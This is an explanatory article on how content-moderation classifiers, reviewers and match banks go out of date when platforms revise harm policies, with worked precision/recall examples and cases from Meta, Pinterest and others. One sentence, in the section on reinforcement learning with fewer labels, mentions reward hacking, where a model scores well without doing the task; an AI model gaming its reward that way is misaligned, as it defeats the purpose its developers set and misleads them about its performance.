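# Concept drift in content moderation when platforms change their definitions of harm

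## How a written rule becomes a verdict, and what changes when the rule does

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against its rules and acting on those that break them. The rules cover hate speech, misinformation, adult content and much else, and platforms rewrite them regularly. A policy revision is a dated change to the written rule that sets which content a platform allows. After a revision, a post that used to break the rule may be allowed, or the reverse, even though the post itself hasn't changed.

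Large platforms rarely apply the written rule directly. Internal guidance, many human decisions, a statistical model and a cut-off score come between the text and the verdict on a post. People produced all of these under an earlier version of the rule, and editing the text does not update them.

### From public rule to verdict

A public rule is usually too general to settle cases. Pinterest translates its broad guidelines into detailed enforcement policies for its operational teams (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). Facebook made its equivalent documents public for the first time in 2018 and promised a searchable archive of later changes (*Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*). A platform can also change its guidance without changing the public rule. According to *Preserving Integrity in Online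 Social Networks*, a survey by Facebook researchers (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), the company updated its guidance to reviewers to make clear that an existing policy on imminent physical harm covered bogus COVID-19 treatments.

Reviewers apply the guidance to posts, and each decision becomes a label, a record that pairs a post with a verdict. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, reviewers also record which policy guided the decision, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), a filing under the EU's law on online platforms. Engineers then use the labels to train a classifier, a model that predicts from labelled examples whether content breaks a rule. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until its predictions fit the labels. The classifier learns the policy only through verdicts that people reached under the version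 in force at the time, because the written rule is not part of the training. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), writing from the audio platform Spotify in *Policy-as-Prompt*, add that relabelling old data after the guidelines change is often impractical, so a training set can hold verdicts from several versions.

The classifier gives each new post a score, roughly the probability of a violation, and thresholds turn the score into an action. As Halevy and colleagues describe it, the platform may remove a post immediately if the score is very high. It sends less certain cases to human reviewers and may demote them (show them to fewer people) in the meantime. At Meta, one model makes the prediction and a separate system chooses between deletion, demotion and review (Meta, 2022). Posts that need context go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass hard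 cases up to policy staff, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. The platform also keeps a match bank, a store of items already judged, so that it can act automatically on copies. The person who posted the content can appeal.

The share of this work that is automated depends heavily on the rule. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid Facebook content in the EU, 19.3 million of them automatically. Spam made up more than half of the automated total. Automation handled about 94% of removals for adult nudity, 49% for hateful conduct and only 11% for violence and incitement. A change to the nudity rule therefore mostly affects classifiers and match banks, while a change to the incitement rule mostly affects people. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals in the same period, and Meta restored 786,034 items after complaints, some of which dated from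 earlier periods.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a phased move to more advanced AI systems, with staff still writing the policies, testing the models and making the highest-impact decisions. Some newer models take the policy as input when they classify content, so each revision no longer requires new labelling and training.

### Two ways for a classifier to go out of date

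Write x for a post and y for its correct label. The joint probability of posts and labels splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), describes what people post, and the second, p(y|x), describes the correct verdict on a given post. In the narrow sense, concept drift is a change in p(y|x) over time. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution, calling a change in p(y|x) alone "real drift" and a change in p(x) alone "virtual drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a 2023 survey, notes that some authors use "concept drift" only for a change in p(y|x) and call a change in p(x) "data drift". The narrower sense suits moderation because the two changes need different remedies.

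Policy-driven drift is concept drift caused by a policy revision, which changes the correct label for the same content. Language drift is a change in what people post, such as new slang or new targets, while the rule stays the same. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) makes the same distinction for newspaper comment sections. It separates new hate speech regulations, or a manager's decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments, from shifts in abusive language and in the people it targets.

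Their own experiment concerns language drift. It used 256,173 reader comments from a large German newspaper, posted between November 2018 and June 2020, and the moderators' decisions on them. Classifiers trained on comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic did sharply worse on comments written during it. But the labels are the moderators' decisions at the time, so if moderators tightened or loosened their standards without announcing it, that would contribute to the same drop, and ordinary moderation logs don't separate this kind of drift from language drift.

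The division is also imprecise, because p(y|x) can change without a policy revision. If a harmless word becomes a slur, the same text needs a new label under the same rule.

### What is unusual about a policy revision

*Learning from Data Streams* (2022), an overview of machine learning on continuously arriving data, defines concept drift as an "unforeseeable" change in the process that generates the data. A policy revision fits that definition badly because the platform drafts the change, picks the date and can prepare for it. The change is also abrupt, unlike gradual drift, in which old and new patterns coexist in shifting proportions. A revision switches the correct label for every affected post at once, even if enforcement takes much longer to change.

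When a platform revises its definition of harm, the posts need not change at all, so a common form of monitoring can miss the revision. Because new labels are expensive, many drift detectors examine only inputs. The method of Tan and colleagues is typical. It takes the training data, a reference window from the same distribution and a window of new data, and splits each into batches. It measures the distances from training batches to reference batches and from training batches to new batches, then runs a paired t-test on the difference. Every quantity in the calculation depends only on the inputs, x. If a revision changes only p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, the test's null hypothesis remains true and the alarm goes off no more often than its preset false-positive rate. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, a detector can find drift only where p(x) changes.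 *Time to Retrain?* (2024) makes the same point about unsupervised detectors generally.

The classifier's output doesn't reveal a rule change either. Its scores depend only on the post, so changing the rule alters neither the distribution of scores nor the number of posts it flags.

In practice, a rule seldom changes while the posts stay the same. Users may start posting what the new rule permits, and platforms sometimes revise a rule because language has changed, a reason Facebook gave in 2018. A drift detector may then raise an alarm, but it will be responding to the change in posts, and its reading doesn't estimate how many labels the revision overturned.

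Relabelling the same items after a policy change shows how the new rule alters verdicts. Pinterest keeps a "golden set" of content labelled by specialists, with each label tied to a fixed version of the policy. Tian and colleagues report that when the policy changes, specialists relabel the set under the new text. Comparing the two sets of labels gives what they call the "policy delta", which is how many items moved from violating to allowed and how many moved the other way. The policy team can see this before anyone changes the enforcement systems. Pinterest tracks changes in content separately, by testing its language model on items newly added to the set.

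### A worked example

Precision and recall measure a classifier's errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags. Both depend on the rule, so changing the rule can change them even if the classifier stays the same.

Suppose 1,125 posts break a rule, and a classifier flags 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. Its precision is 900/1,000, or 0.90, and its recall is 900/1,125, or 0.80. The precision figure is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision for all of Meta's systems and reviewers combined at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

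Suppose the platform narrows the rule with an exception that permits a third of the violations the classifier caught and a third of those it missed. Of the 900 correct flags, 300 become mistakes. If the platform instead widens the rule to cover 500 more posts, none of which the classifier flags, the classifier misses 500 more violations.

| | Old rule | Narrower rule | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|---|
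| Posts flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged correctly | 900 | 600 | 900 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Violations missed | 225 | 150 | 725 |
| All violations | 1,125 | 750 | 1,625 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

After the narrowing, the classifier over-enforces, and wrongful flags quadruple. After the widening, it under-enforces and misses more than three times as many violations as before. A revision that did both would leave precision at 0.60 and recall at 0.48, though the classifier would still flag 1,000 posts.

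The example assumes that the posts, the classifier and the threshold stay fixed, that the new labels are right, and that no human reviewer catches the errors. It counts every post equally, however many people view it. The two assumptions about where the affected posts fall have a larger effect on the results. If the classifier had flagged all 375 newly permitted posts, precision would drop to about 0.53 and recall to 0.70. If the exception covered all 225 missed violations and only 150 flagged ones, precision would be 0.75 and recall 1.00. Narrowing the rule can therefore raise or lower recall, but it cannot raise precision.

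When a definition of harm widens, precision and recall swap roles. Precision cannot fall and may improve. If all 100 posts wrongly flagged under the old rule were among the 500 newly forbidden ones, precision would rise to 1.00, but recall would still fall, to about 0.62. Recall avoids falling only if the classifier already flags at least 80% of the newly forbidden posts, which could happen if the rule expands slightly to cover the kind of posts it was already over-flagging.

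If a narrower rule exempts a third of the old violations, and those posts are spread evenly across the classifier's scores, no threshold can raise precision above two thirds. To do better, the classifier has to distinguish exempt posts from forbidden ones, but the old labels marked both as violations and so did not train it to do this.

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real posts. The team, mostly from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, assembled 50,000 posts on antagonism between men and women and had moderators grade each at one of four risk levels. The researchers then introduced four exemptions, including one for people voicing frustration at not finding a partner and one for factual discussion of a single individual. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, although the posts themselves stayed the same. Averaged over the four levels, a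 fine-tuned language model's precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

Precision and recall both fell, even though the revision only relaxed the rule, because there are four risk labels instead of two. When an exemption moves a post from medium to low risk and the model still labels it medium, the error lowers precision for medium and recall for low. The fall is about as large as expected if the model kept applying the old rule. With a fifth of the labels changed, a model that had been right three times in four would lose about 15 points but regain a few where an old mistake happened to match a new label. Safety experts simulated the exemptions, so the result shows how a model performs after a change of this size but is little evidence of how large a typical revision is.

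On a live platform, neither error is visible until someone relabels content under the new rule. Meta's *Precision*, a page explaining the metric, describes how staff relabel samples of content the company has acted on. If those staff still worked from the old text, measured precision would stay at 0.90 after the narrowing. Recall is harder to measure because the missed violations are scattered among everything nobody flagged. Platforms more often publish prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Widening the rule raises prevalence immediately, provided the people labelling the sample apply the new text.

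Complaints are another signal, but they are more useful when a rule narrows than when it widens. Meta monitors how many automated actions users appeal and how often the appeals succeed. After a rule narrows, the success rate should rise if the reviewers know the new rule. After a rule widens, the newly forbidden posts stay up, so their authors have nothing to appeal. The platform then depends on other users to report the posts, and to complain if a report doesn't lead to removal. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 1.94 million complaints in the EU about reports of unpaid Facebook content and removed 190,252 items as a result.

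These errors last as long as the enforcement lag, the time between a rule taking effect and the system applying it reliably. A platform that knows the date in advance can start before the rule takes effect, but a classifier that needs new labels and retraining can take months to adapt.

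## Retraining classifiers after a rule change

Most of those months go into producing labels, which requires people who understand the new rule. Computing takes less time. For *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained 60 toxicity classifiers in hundreds of GPU hours, or roughly three to fifteen hours of processor time each. They used fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on one task after it has been trained on general text. A large platform's models are bigger, and many also handle images and video, but a company can shorten the training by buying more processors.

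### From new guidance to a deployed model

Reviewers have to interpret a new rule the same way before anyone labels posts. At YouTube, according to Google (2022), once a first group of moderators applies the draft guidelines accurately, the company revises them until a larger and more varied group does about as well, which can take a few months. It then trains its models and tests whether they have enough context to pick out posts for review, and launches the policy only after that. Most of the delay comes before the rule takes effect, so the enforcement lag looks short, but posts that the company has already decided to forbid stay up in the meantime. A platform that announces a revision with immediate effect has to do the same work while the rule is already in force.

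Labelling is slow partly because violations are scarce. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that about 1% of online speech is hateful, so labelling random posts yields few examples. Teams therefore search by keyword or use an existing model to find candidates, but both methods favour violations that people already know about. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* reports that trained reviewers produce several hundred labels a week, and that repeated rounds of review add weeks to each cycle. At 300 labels a week, producing 3,000 takes ten weeks, not counting repeat reviews.

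Some old labels can be kept after a rule change. If the new rule is narrower, permitted posts stay permitted, so the team only needs to recheck those labelled as violations. If it is wider, the team has to look for new violations among the previously permitted posts, which are far more numerous. For new topics, Halevy and colleagues suggest programmatic labelling, in which engineers write rough rules that label posts automatically. These labels are noisy, but they give human labellers a pool with more violations in it.

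After retraining a classifier, engineers have to reset its thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from the new model may not mean the same thing as 0.8 from the old one. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure for toxicity classifiers in *DriftGuard*. They try every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and keep those that catch at least 85% of toxic examples. They then pick the one with the best macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall and averages over the two classes. The search needs labelled posts that the model has not trained on, so Xin and colleagues set aside half of their new examples for it.

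Testing the new model requires more labels, such as those in a relabelled reference set like Pinterest's. A platform can then run the model on part of its traffic and compare the prevalence of violations with and without it.

This work can repeat for each language and type of content. Halevy and colleagues count over 100 languages on social networks and note that one policy change may mean retraining several classifiers. Wired's *Facebook Says Its New AI Can Identify More Problems Faster* (2021) reports that in late 2021 Facebook had automated systems for finding hate speech and terrorism content in just over 50 languages, and that there were internal worries about too little training data for dialects of Arabic. Even when a rule takes effect worldwide on one date, automated enforcement therefore starts at different times in different languages. Where no classifier exists, enforcement depends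 on user reports and reviewers.

### How long retraining takes

In *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), Meta said that collecting and labelling examples of one new type of content takes "several months". Wired reported Facebook's own figure of around six months to automate a new rule. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) of Meta give a shorter, more recent estimate in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*. They say that every policy change means retraining the full system for text, images and video, which typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training. Tech Policy Press' *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale* gives "weeks or even months" for the relabelling alone.

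The drop from months to weeks may not be a real trend, since the figures cover different stages of the work and none includes writing the guidance. They are also round numbers, not measurements of how long a particular revision took to go from its effective date to reliable enforcement. Most come from people presenting a faster alternative, who have some reason to make the old process look slow. *CoPE* (2025), which introduces one such alternative, also says that policy changes have historically outpaced updates to moderation models, but gives no figure.

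A slow cycle also gives language more time to drift while the team is labelling. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian experiment with two classifiers trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017. The classifiers' F1 scores, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.23 and 0.28 over six months of later tweets.

### The choice Facebook's researchers described

Halevy and colleagues wrote in 2020 that when a policy changes and fast retraining is difficult, a company can be slow to implement the change, implement it quickly and make mistakes, or overuse human reviewers.

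Their example is political advertising, whose definition they say is often in flux. After a revision, the classification may change for an ad for solar panels, or for one from a non-political group calling for action on climate change. This matters even though nobody removes the ad, because Facebook required advertisers in this category to confirm their identity and location and to add a "Paid for by" disclaimer, and it kept the ads in a public library for seven years. If the definition widens and the classifier isn't updated in time, a campaign about climate legislation runs without a disclaimer. If the platform retrains the classifier too hastily, a company that installs solar panels might have to provide identity papers.

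Human review works better as a stopgap when a rule narrows, because reviewers can check the posts the old classifier flags before the platform acts on them. If the rule widens, they would have to read everything the classifier lets through. Reviewers' time is also limited, and covering for an outdated classifier leaves them less of it for other work. Halevy and colleagues mention that reviewer availability dropped suddenly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

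### Few-Shot Learner

In December 2021 Meta announced Few-Shot Learner, a system meant to reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a new rule. Meta trained it first on billions of general language examples, then on violating and borderline posts labelled over the years, and finally on condensed text explaining a new policy.

The system takes three inputs. One is the whole post, including its text, image and links. Another is information about the policy, such as its definition. The third, when available, is a set of extra labelled examples that serve as demonstrations. Meta described three modes of use:

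- zero-shot, with a policy description and no examples;
- few-shot with demonstration, with a description and fewer than 50 examples;
- low-shot with fine-tuning, in which engineers train the base model further on a small number of examples.

The underlying method comes from Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*. An ordinary classifier turns a post x into a vector h(x), a list of numbers, and computes

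p(y|x) = softmax(W · h(x)),

where the softmax function turns scores into probabilities and W is a matrix that training has to fill in from scratch for each rule. Until labels arrive, "class 1" means nothing. Wang and colleagues replace the class with a sentence s, such as "This is hate speech", and ask whether the post entails it, meaning that the sentence follows from the post:

p(entailment | x, s) = softmax(W · h(x, s)).

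The entailment task stays the same when the sentence s changes, so W can come from earlier training on general entailment data. To apply the model to another rule, an engineer changes s and adds a few examples.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on hate speech in tweets, with eight labelled examples per class. It reached 76.6% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.0% on the same examples and 94.3% on all 3,000 training tweets. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.8%. Without the earlier entailment training, the method reached only 71.2%, so most of its gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from that training and little from rewriting the label as a sentence.

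The wording of the sentence also mattered, in a way that is awkward for anyone enforcing a precise definition. "This tweet contains hate speech" scored 82.6%, and "This tweet contains offensive words" scored slightly higher, at 83.2%, though a rule against offensive words is a different rule. Even "It is peace and love" reached 74.3%, so much of the performance evidently came from the sixteen examples. These are averages over five small training sets, with standard deviations of two to five points, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

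Facebook told Wired that the time needed to automate a new rule had fallen with its production system from around six months to about six weeks. It said the system was already helping to enforce a COVID-19 vaccine rule introduced that September.

Meta compared prevalence before and after it rolled out Few-Shot Learner and wrote that the system had "helped reduce" it, but did not give the size of the change, the precision or the recall. The gains it did quantify, 12% on average and up to 55%, compare the research method with other few-shot methods on standard tests. For hate speech, *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* credits the fall in prevalence to Few-Shot Learner together with existing classifiers, other technical improvements and changes to News Feed, so the system's own contribution is unknown. Meta also acknowledged that AI had a long way to go before it could take in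 "dozens of pages of policy text" and enforce them immediately.

### Getting by with fewer labels

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same bottleneck. It compares ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy labelled answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. On three real moderation tasks, reinforcement learning needed up to ten to a hundred times less data. At the upper end, a few dozen labels would replace several thousand. The researchers had to deal with problems including reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

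Ahmed and colleagues split the classifier into two models. The first describes an advertisement and the page it links to in text, and the second, which is text-only, reads the description with the policy and gives a verdict. After a revision, the platform retrains only the second. To create training examples for a new policy, another model writes descriptions of misleading versions of legitimate ads. A verdict model trained without any real violations had an F1 score on violations within 0.2% of that of a model trained on the full data, but the test covered only misleading advertising. The describing model also learns to emphasize whatever previously helped the verdict model, so if a revision depends on a detail that the descriptions omit, the platform would have to retrain both.

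Lu and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. Their system compares each new post with a library of 40,000 labelled cases, finds the 16 most similar, and decides by a vote among those that are similar enough. When the rule changes, staff edit the labels in the library. After the simulated revision that lowered a fine-tuned model's precision by about 12 points, this system's precision fell by less than two. But the researchers already had labels for both the old and new rules, so they didn't have to relabel the library by hand. If the revision affected a fifth of the library, as it did in the whole dataset, staff would have to change 8,000 labels, which would again take months at several hundred a week.

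### How far detectors matched Facebook's written rules

A retrained model still has to match the rule as written. Zheng and colleagues tested this for Facebook's hate speech policy as of November 2022, which they divided into 41 guidelines. They collected 7,704 examples, some hateful under a particular guideline and others harmless but similar. Existing datasets covered some guidelines poorly. For the ban on offering services to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, the annotators found three matching examples and had to create the rest themselves or with a language model. The labelling took about seven weeks of work over seven months.

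The four detectors tested came from Google, OpenAI, Facebook and the Cardiff NLP research group. On average, they missed 34% of hateful examples in the most severe of the policy's four tiers and 59% in the third. They also wrongly flagged 47% of the harmless examples that went with the most severe tier. OpenAI's detector had the lowest overall failure rate, 29%, while Facebook's and Cardiff's failed on 40%.

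These numbers are weak evidence about enforcement on Facebook itself. The Facebook detector was a public research model, and the researchers chose harmless examples that were hard to tell from hateful ones. Developers had also built some of the detectors to apply policies other than Facebook's. The test therefore reasonably approximates a rule change, because each detector applied one definition of hate and the testers marked it by another. OpenAI's results on other public test sets show how much the definition matters. Its detector missed under 1% of the hateful examples in one set and 95% in another, though the sets differ in their posts as well as their definitions.

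Zheng and colleagues then retrained a model with half of their examples added to its original training data. Its failure rate on the held-out examples fell from 42% to 28%. But on a separate set of tweets about the 2020 US election, the share of hateful posts it missed rose from 53% to 66%. Testing only the new rule would not have revealed this increase. Balancing the hateful and harmless examples removed the increase and left the failure rate on Facebook's guidelines at 30%.

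### Equally good models, different verdicts

Retraining a classifier can change its verdicts on content that the rule change doesn't affect. Gomez and colleagues studied predictive multiplicity, in which models with about the same overall accuracy give conflicting answers on individual items. They fine-tuned one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the starting weights and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 models whose error was close to that of a published reference model and ran them on four public datasets.

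At least two of the 35 models disagreed on 34% of the texts. That figure grows with the number of models, but a platform that retrains usually replaces one model with another, so the average disagreement between two models is a better guide. It was 8.3%, or about one text in twelve. In a second family of 16 models, the two figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. The datasets were deliberately hard, and the reference model's accuracy on them ranged from 58% to 83%, so the rate on ordinary posts is probably lower. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the models also disagreed on some sentences that human annotators had labelled unanimously.

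Suppose a revision changes the correct label of 3% of the posts in a test set, and the platform retrains its classifier. If the old and new models would have disagreed on 8% of the posts even without the revision, most of the changed verdicts have no basis in the new rule. A user whose post comes down the week after a policy announcement will still blame the policy. One way to separate the effect of the rule change from that of retraining is to train a control model on the old labels with a new seed and count how many verdicts change. Another is to train several models and take a majority vote, which takes more computation and decides the closest cases by a narrow margin.

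Gomez and colleagues argue that disagreement between models trained with different random seeds is also a legal problem, because international human rights law requires restrictions on speech to follow rules, and a verdict that depends on a random seed doesn't follow a rule. Human reviewers disagree too, but they can give reasons that others can examine. Nobody can tell from a single deployed model which of its verdicts another seed would have reversed.

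### What drift detectors measure

If retraining is this costly, a platform needs to know when to do it. DriftGuard, the system of Xin and colleagues, compares a recent batch of posts with a reference batch and updates the classifier when any of its monitors rises past a set limit. It has five kinds:

- text drift, the distance between the two batches' distributions of short character sequences;
- identity harm, the change in how many posts annotators mark as attacks on identity groups, and in how severe they are;
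- uncertainty, the change in how close the classifier's scores are to 50–50;
- toxic risk, the change in the average toxicity score and in the share of posts flagged;
- missed content, the change in the share of all posts that are toxic but not flagged.

On Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments from news sites, the share of identity attacks rose by 3.3 percentage points and missed content by 1.2, both well over their limits of half a point. Text drift was only 0.08, far below its limit of 0.30, because it measures language in general and did not reflect the change in who was under attack. In a second test, on hate speech written to fool classifiers, text drift reached 0.28 and again triggered no alarm, though a limit of 0.25 would have triggered one.

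This design is well suited to detecting language drift. New slang changes the character sequences, unfamiliar phrasing can make the classifier less certain, and a new target appears in the identity annotations. When only the rule changes, text drift, uncertainty and toxic risk stay the same, but missed content can change because it depends on labels. If annotators apply the new rule, a wider rule raises missed content and sets off the alarm. A narrower rule can only lower it, and the alarm responds only to increases, so the classifier could keep removing newly permitted posts without triggering any monitor. Xin and colleagues list policy changes among the real-world conditions that their offline tests leave out.

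DriftGuard is more useful for deciding which posts to retrain on. Each update uses 800 examples, chosen to favour toxic posts the classifier is likely to miss, harmless ones it is likely to flag and cases near the boundary. Retraining on these raised recall on the posts written to fool classifiers from 71% to 85%, while 800 random examples balanced between toxic and harmless raised it to 82%. But the selection requires knowing which posts are toxic, so after a rule change someone has to relabel a pool of posts under the new rule before the method can choose from it.

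## Human reviewers and stored decisions that keep applying the old rule

Relabelling posts under a new rule works only if the reviewers have learned the rule. Large platforms rely on thousands of reviewers, many of them employed by contractors, and all of them have to learn the change before their labels are reliable.

### How a revision reaches reviewers

In 2018 several dozen Facebook employees met every other Tuesday to set rules, and the company sent the guidelines to more than 7,500 moderators, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by the New Straits Times (2019). The guidance also changed between meetings. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a Facebook moderation contractor in Phoenix, and described near-daily changes and clarifications. Reviewers there worked from the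 public standards, a longer set of internal guidelines and a 15,000-word supplement called Known Questions, which Facebook merged into the internal guidelines in 2018.

Under a January 2019 update, moderators had to take recent romantic upheaval into account when they judged hatred toward a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rule, but it became acceptable if the writer mentioned having just split up with a boyfriend. A reviewer who missed the update would keep removing such statements even when they mentioned a recent breakup, and each removal would add a wrong label to the records.

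Meta said in 2021 that when a rule changes, operations staff write detailed guidelines into the review tool, and trainers explain a minor update in a short video and a larger one in a class. This takes two weeks, after which Meta publishes the change and begins enforcing it. New reviewers get at least 80 hours with a live instructor and then practise on a copy of the review system, according to Meta's 2024 description. A test after training is useful because attending a class doesn't show that a reviewer can apply the rule. Meta reported for the second half of 2025 that its extra training on blasphemy accusations included regional examples and a final assessment.

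Meta has kept its internal guidance in English, although it published the Community Standards in 68 translations. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for an Arabic version to help moderators judge when a slur is permissible. Meta declined in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, arguing that the guidance changes so quickly that translations would lag behind it and be unreliable. A late translation would leave some reviewers applying the old rule while others applied the new one. But if the guidance stays only in English, reviewers will always have to match posts in one language against fine distinctions written in another.

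Meta supplements the guidance with lists of slurs for each market and audits these lists once a year. A word that is no longer offensive can therefore stay on a list for months unless regional staff propose a revision sooner.

### What accuracy audits can detect

At the Phoenix site, a reviewer made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook selected 50 or 60 of them at random for audit. A second Cognizant employee checked these decisions, and Facebook staff reviewed a subset of those checks. The target was 95% agreement. Newton reports that the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s and was at around 92% in early 2019.

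These audits are poorly suited to catching a missed revision. Suppose a rule change affects 2% of a reviewer's decisions and the reviewer gets all of those wrong. The weekly sample of 55 decisions would contain about one of them, and the expected score would fall by two points. At a true accuracy of 92%, chance alone moves the weekly score by nearly four points (one standard error). Across a site of 1,000 reviewers, the audits would include about 1,100 decisions under the changed rule each week, enough to detect the problem, but only if someone calculates accuracy for that rule separately.

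The score also measures agreement. One moderator told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct. If reviewers and auditors use the same outdated guidance, they will agree and the score will stay high.

### When internal guidance departs from the rule

Some of the guidance that the New York Times obtained in 2018 had not kept up with political changes in countries such as Sri Lanka and Bosnia, according to Engadget's *Facebook's leaked moderation 'rulebook' is as confused as you'd think* (2018). Other guidance was apparently wrong from the start. One slide told moderators that any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law, but the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun said the law prohibits blasphemy only in certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to inflame violence (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Inside Facebook’s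 Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, 2018).

Platforms can also lose guidance, as the Oversight Board's 2021 decision *Öcalan's isolation* describes. Facebook listed as dangerous both Abdullah Öcalan and the armed group he helped found, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's solitary confinement, the company wrote internal guidance that let users discuss the conditions in which people it had listed as dangerous are held. It failed to transfer this guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018. The text survived in a training annex, where reviewers were unlikely to find it.

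In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and called for discussion of his isolation. An automated system flagged the post, a moderator removed it, and a second moderator upheld the removal. Facebook found the missing guidance only after the Board had taken the case, and it restored the post on April 23. No public rule mentioned the exception, so users couldn't point out that reviewers were ignoring it. When the Board asked how many other posts the company had wrongly removed during those three years, Facebook answered that it was "not technically feasible" to find out. It also said that it didn't collect error rates for individual rules within its policy on dangerous individuals and organizations.

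Meta had already written the guidance, but restoring it took far longer than the two weeks the company allows for training. On August 6, Meta said the guidance would be fully in place within the next two weeks, nearly four months after it restored the post.

### Labels from two versions in one training set

The Board also recommended that Facebook check its classifiers and, where necessary, remove training data produced by reviewers who had lacked the 2017 guidance. Meta declined, explaining that reviewers answer a series of questions about each post and that these answers help train its automated systems. The missing guidance was supplementary material, not one of these questions, so in Meta's view no training data came directly from it.

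That reply doesn't settle the matter, because Meta wrote in the same response that supplementary material makes reviewers' decisions more accurate. If a reviewer without the guidance says that a post supports a dangerous person, but would have said otherwise with it, then the loss of the guidance has changed the label. The affected labels may be a small share of the training set, but they would be concentrated on the posts that the exception was meant to protect.

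A simple model shows how long old labels can affect a classifier. Take one kind of post whose correct label changes with a revision, and let α be the share of training labels for that kind that reviewers produced under the old rule. If the revision permits these posts, the old labels are 1 (violation) and the new ones are 0. A classifier that fits its training data well will give them a score of about

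α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0 = α.

If the revision instead forbids posts that were previously allowed, the score is about 1 − α.

Suppose a platform always trains on the most recent 24 months of labels, and reviewers produce them at a steady rate. Three months after a rule narrows, α, the share of labels made under the old rule, is 21/24, and even a freshly retrained classifier scores the newly permitted posts at about 0.88. If the removal threshold is 0.5, the platform keeps removing those posts for a year after the change, even with continued retraining. If the rule widens instead, the platform takes a year to start removing the newly forbidden posts.

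This assumes that the classifier can recognise the affected kind of post and that every reviewer adopts the new rule on the first day. The period is longer if some reviewers adopt the rule late. It is also longer if the classifier deletes posts automatically, because a reviewer may then see a deleted post only if its author appeals, so new labels for permitted posts arrive slowly.

Recording the version of the guidance with each label, as Pinterest does for its reference set, is a better remedy than discarding all the old labels. Discarding them would avoid the problem but waste those that the revision didn't affect. The date of a label is a weaker substitute for the version, because reviewers may not have had the guidance that was current on that date. From 2018 to 2021, Facebook's reviewers labeled discussions of Öcalan's imprisonment without the 2017 guidance.

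Meta's audits of training data have since concentrated on coverage. In 2025 the company finished checking whether its video classifiers for dangerous organizations had training examples from enough languages, dialects, regions and conflicts. The Oversight Board has also asked Meta to update its hateful conduct data with examples of emojis in all languages, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*.

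### How match banks work

An entry in a match bank stays in force until someone removes it, whereas in a classifier new labels gradually outweigh old ones. The fullest public account of how Meta's banks work is in the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* decision (2022), which draws on the company's answers to 26 questions.

A reviewer first identifies an image or video as suitable for banking. For banks that cover dangerous individuals and organizations, two reviewers must agree to add an item. Software then converts the item into a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and assigns it to a bank for one policy or one section of a policy. When a user uploads something, the system computes its hash and compares it with those in the bank. An exact hash finds only identical files, but a perceptual hash gives similar strings to images that look alike, so it can also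 find resized or compressed copies.

When content matches an item in a bank, the system takes the action staff have chosen for that bank. It can delete the content, cover it with a warning screen or leave it alone. It leaves content alone when the match is in an "ignore" bank, which holds harmless items that other systems might otherwise remove. The system checks some banks only against new uploads and others also against content already on the platform.

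The hash represents only the image, not the caption, the person posting it or the current rule. If a revision permits an image when someone shares it to condemn violence, the bank can't distinguish those posts from others containing the image. An outdated entry in an "ignore" bank causes the opposite error by protecting copies of an image that a wider rule now forbids.

Requiring two reviewers to agree protects well against carelessness. If each would wrongly bank 8% of harmless images, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly bank only about 0.6% of them. But the requirement gives little protection when both reviewers work from the same outdated guidance, because they make the same mistakes. Banks can also supply guidance to people reviewing a banked item, so an old entry may influence the reviewer who could have corrected it.

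### The Colombian police cartoon

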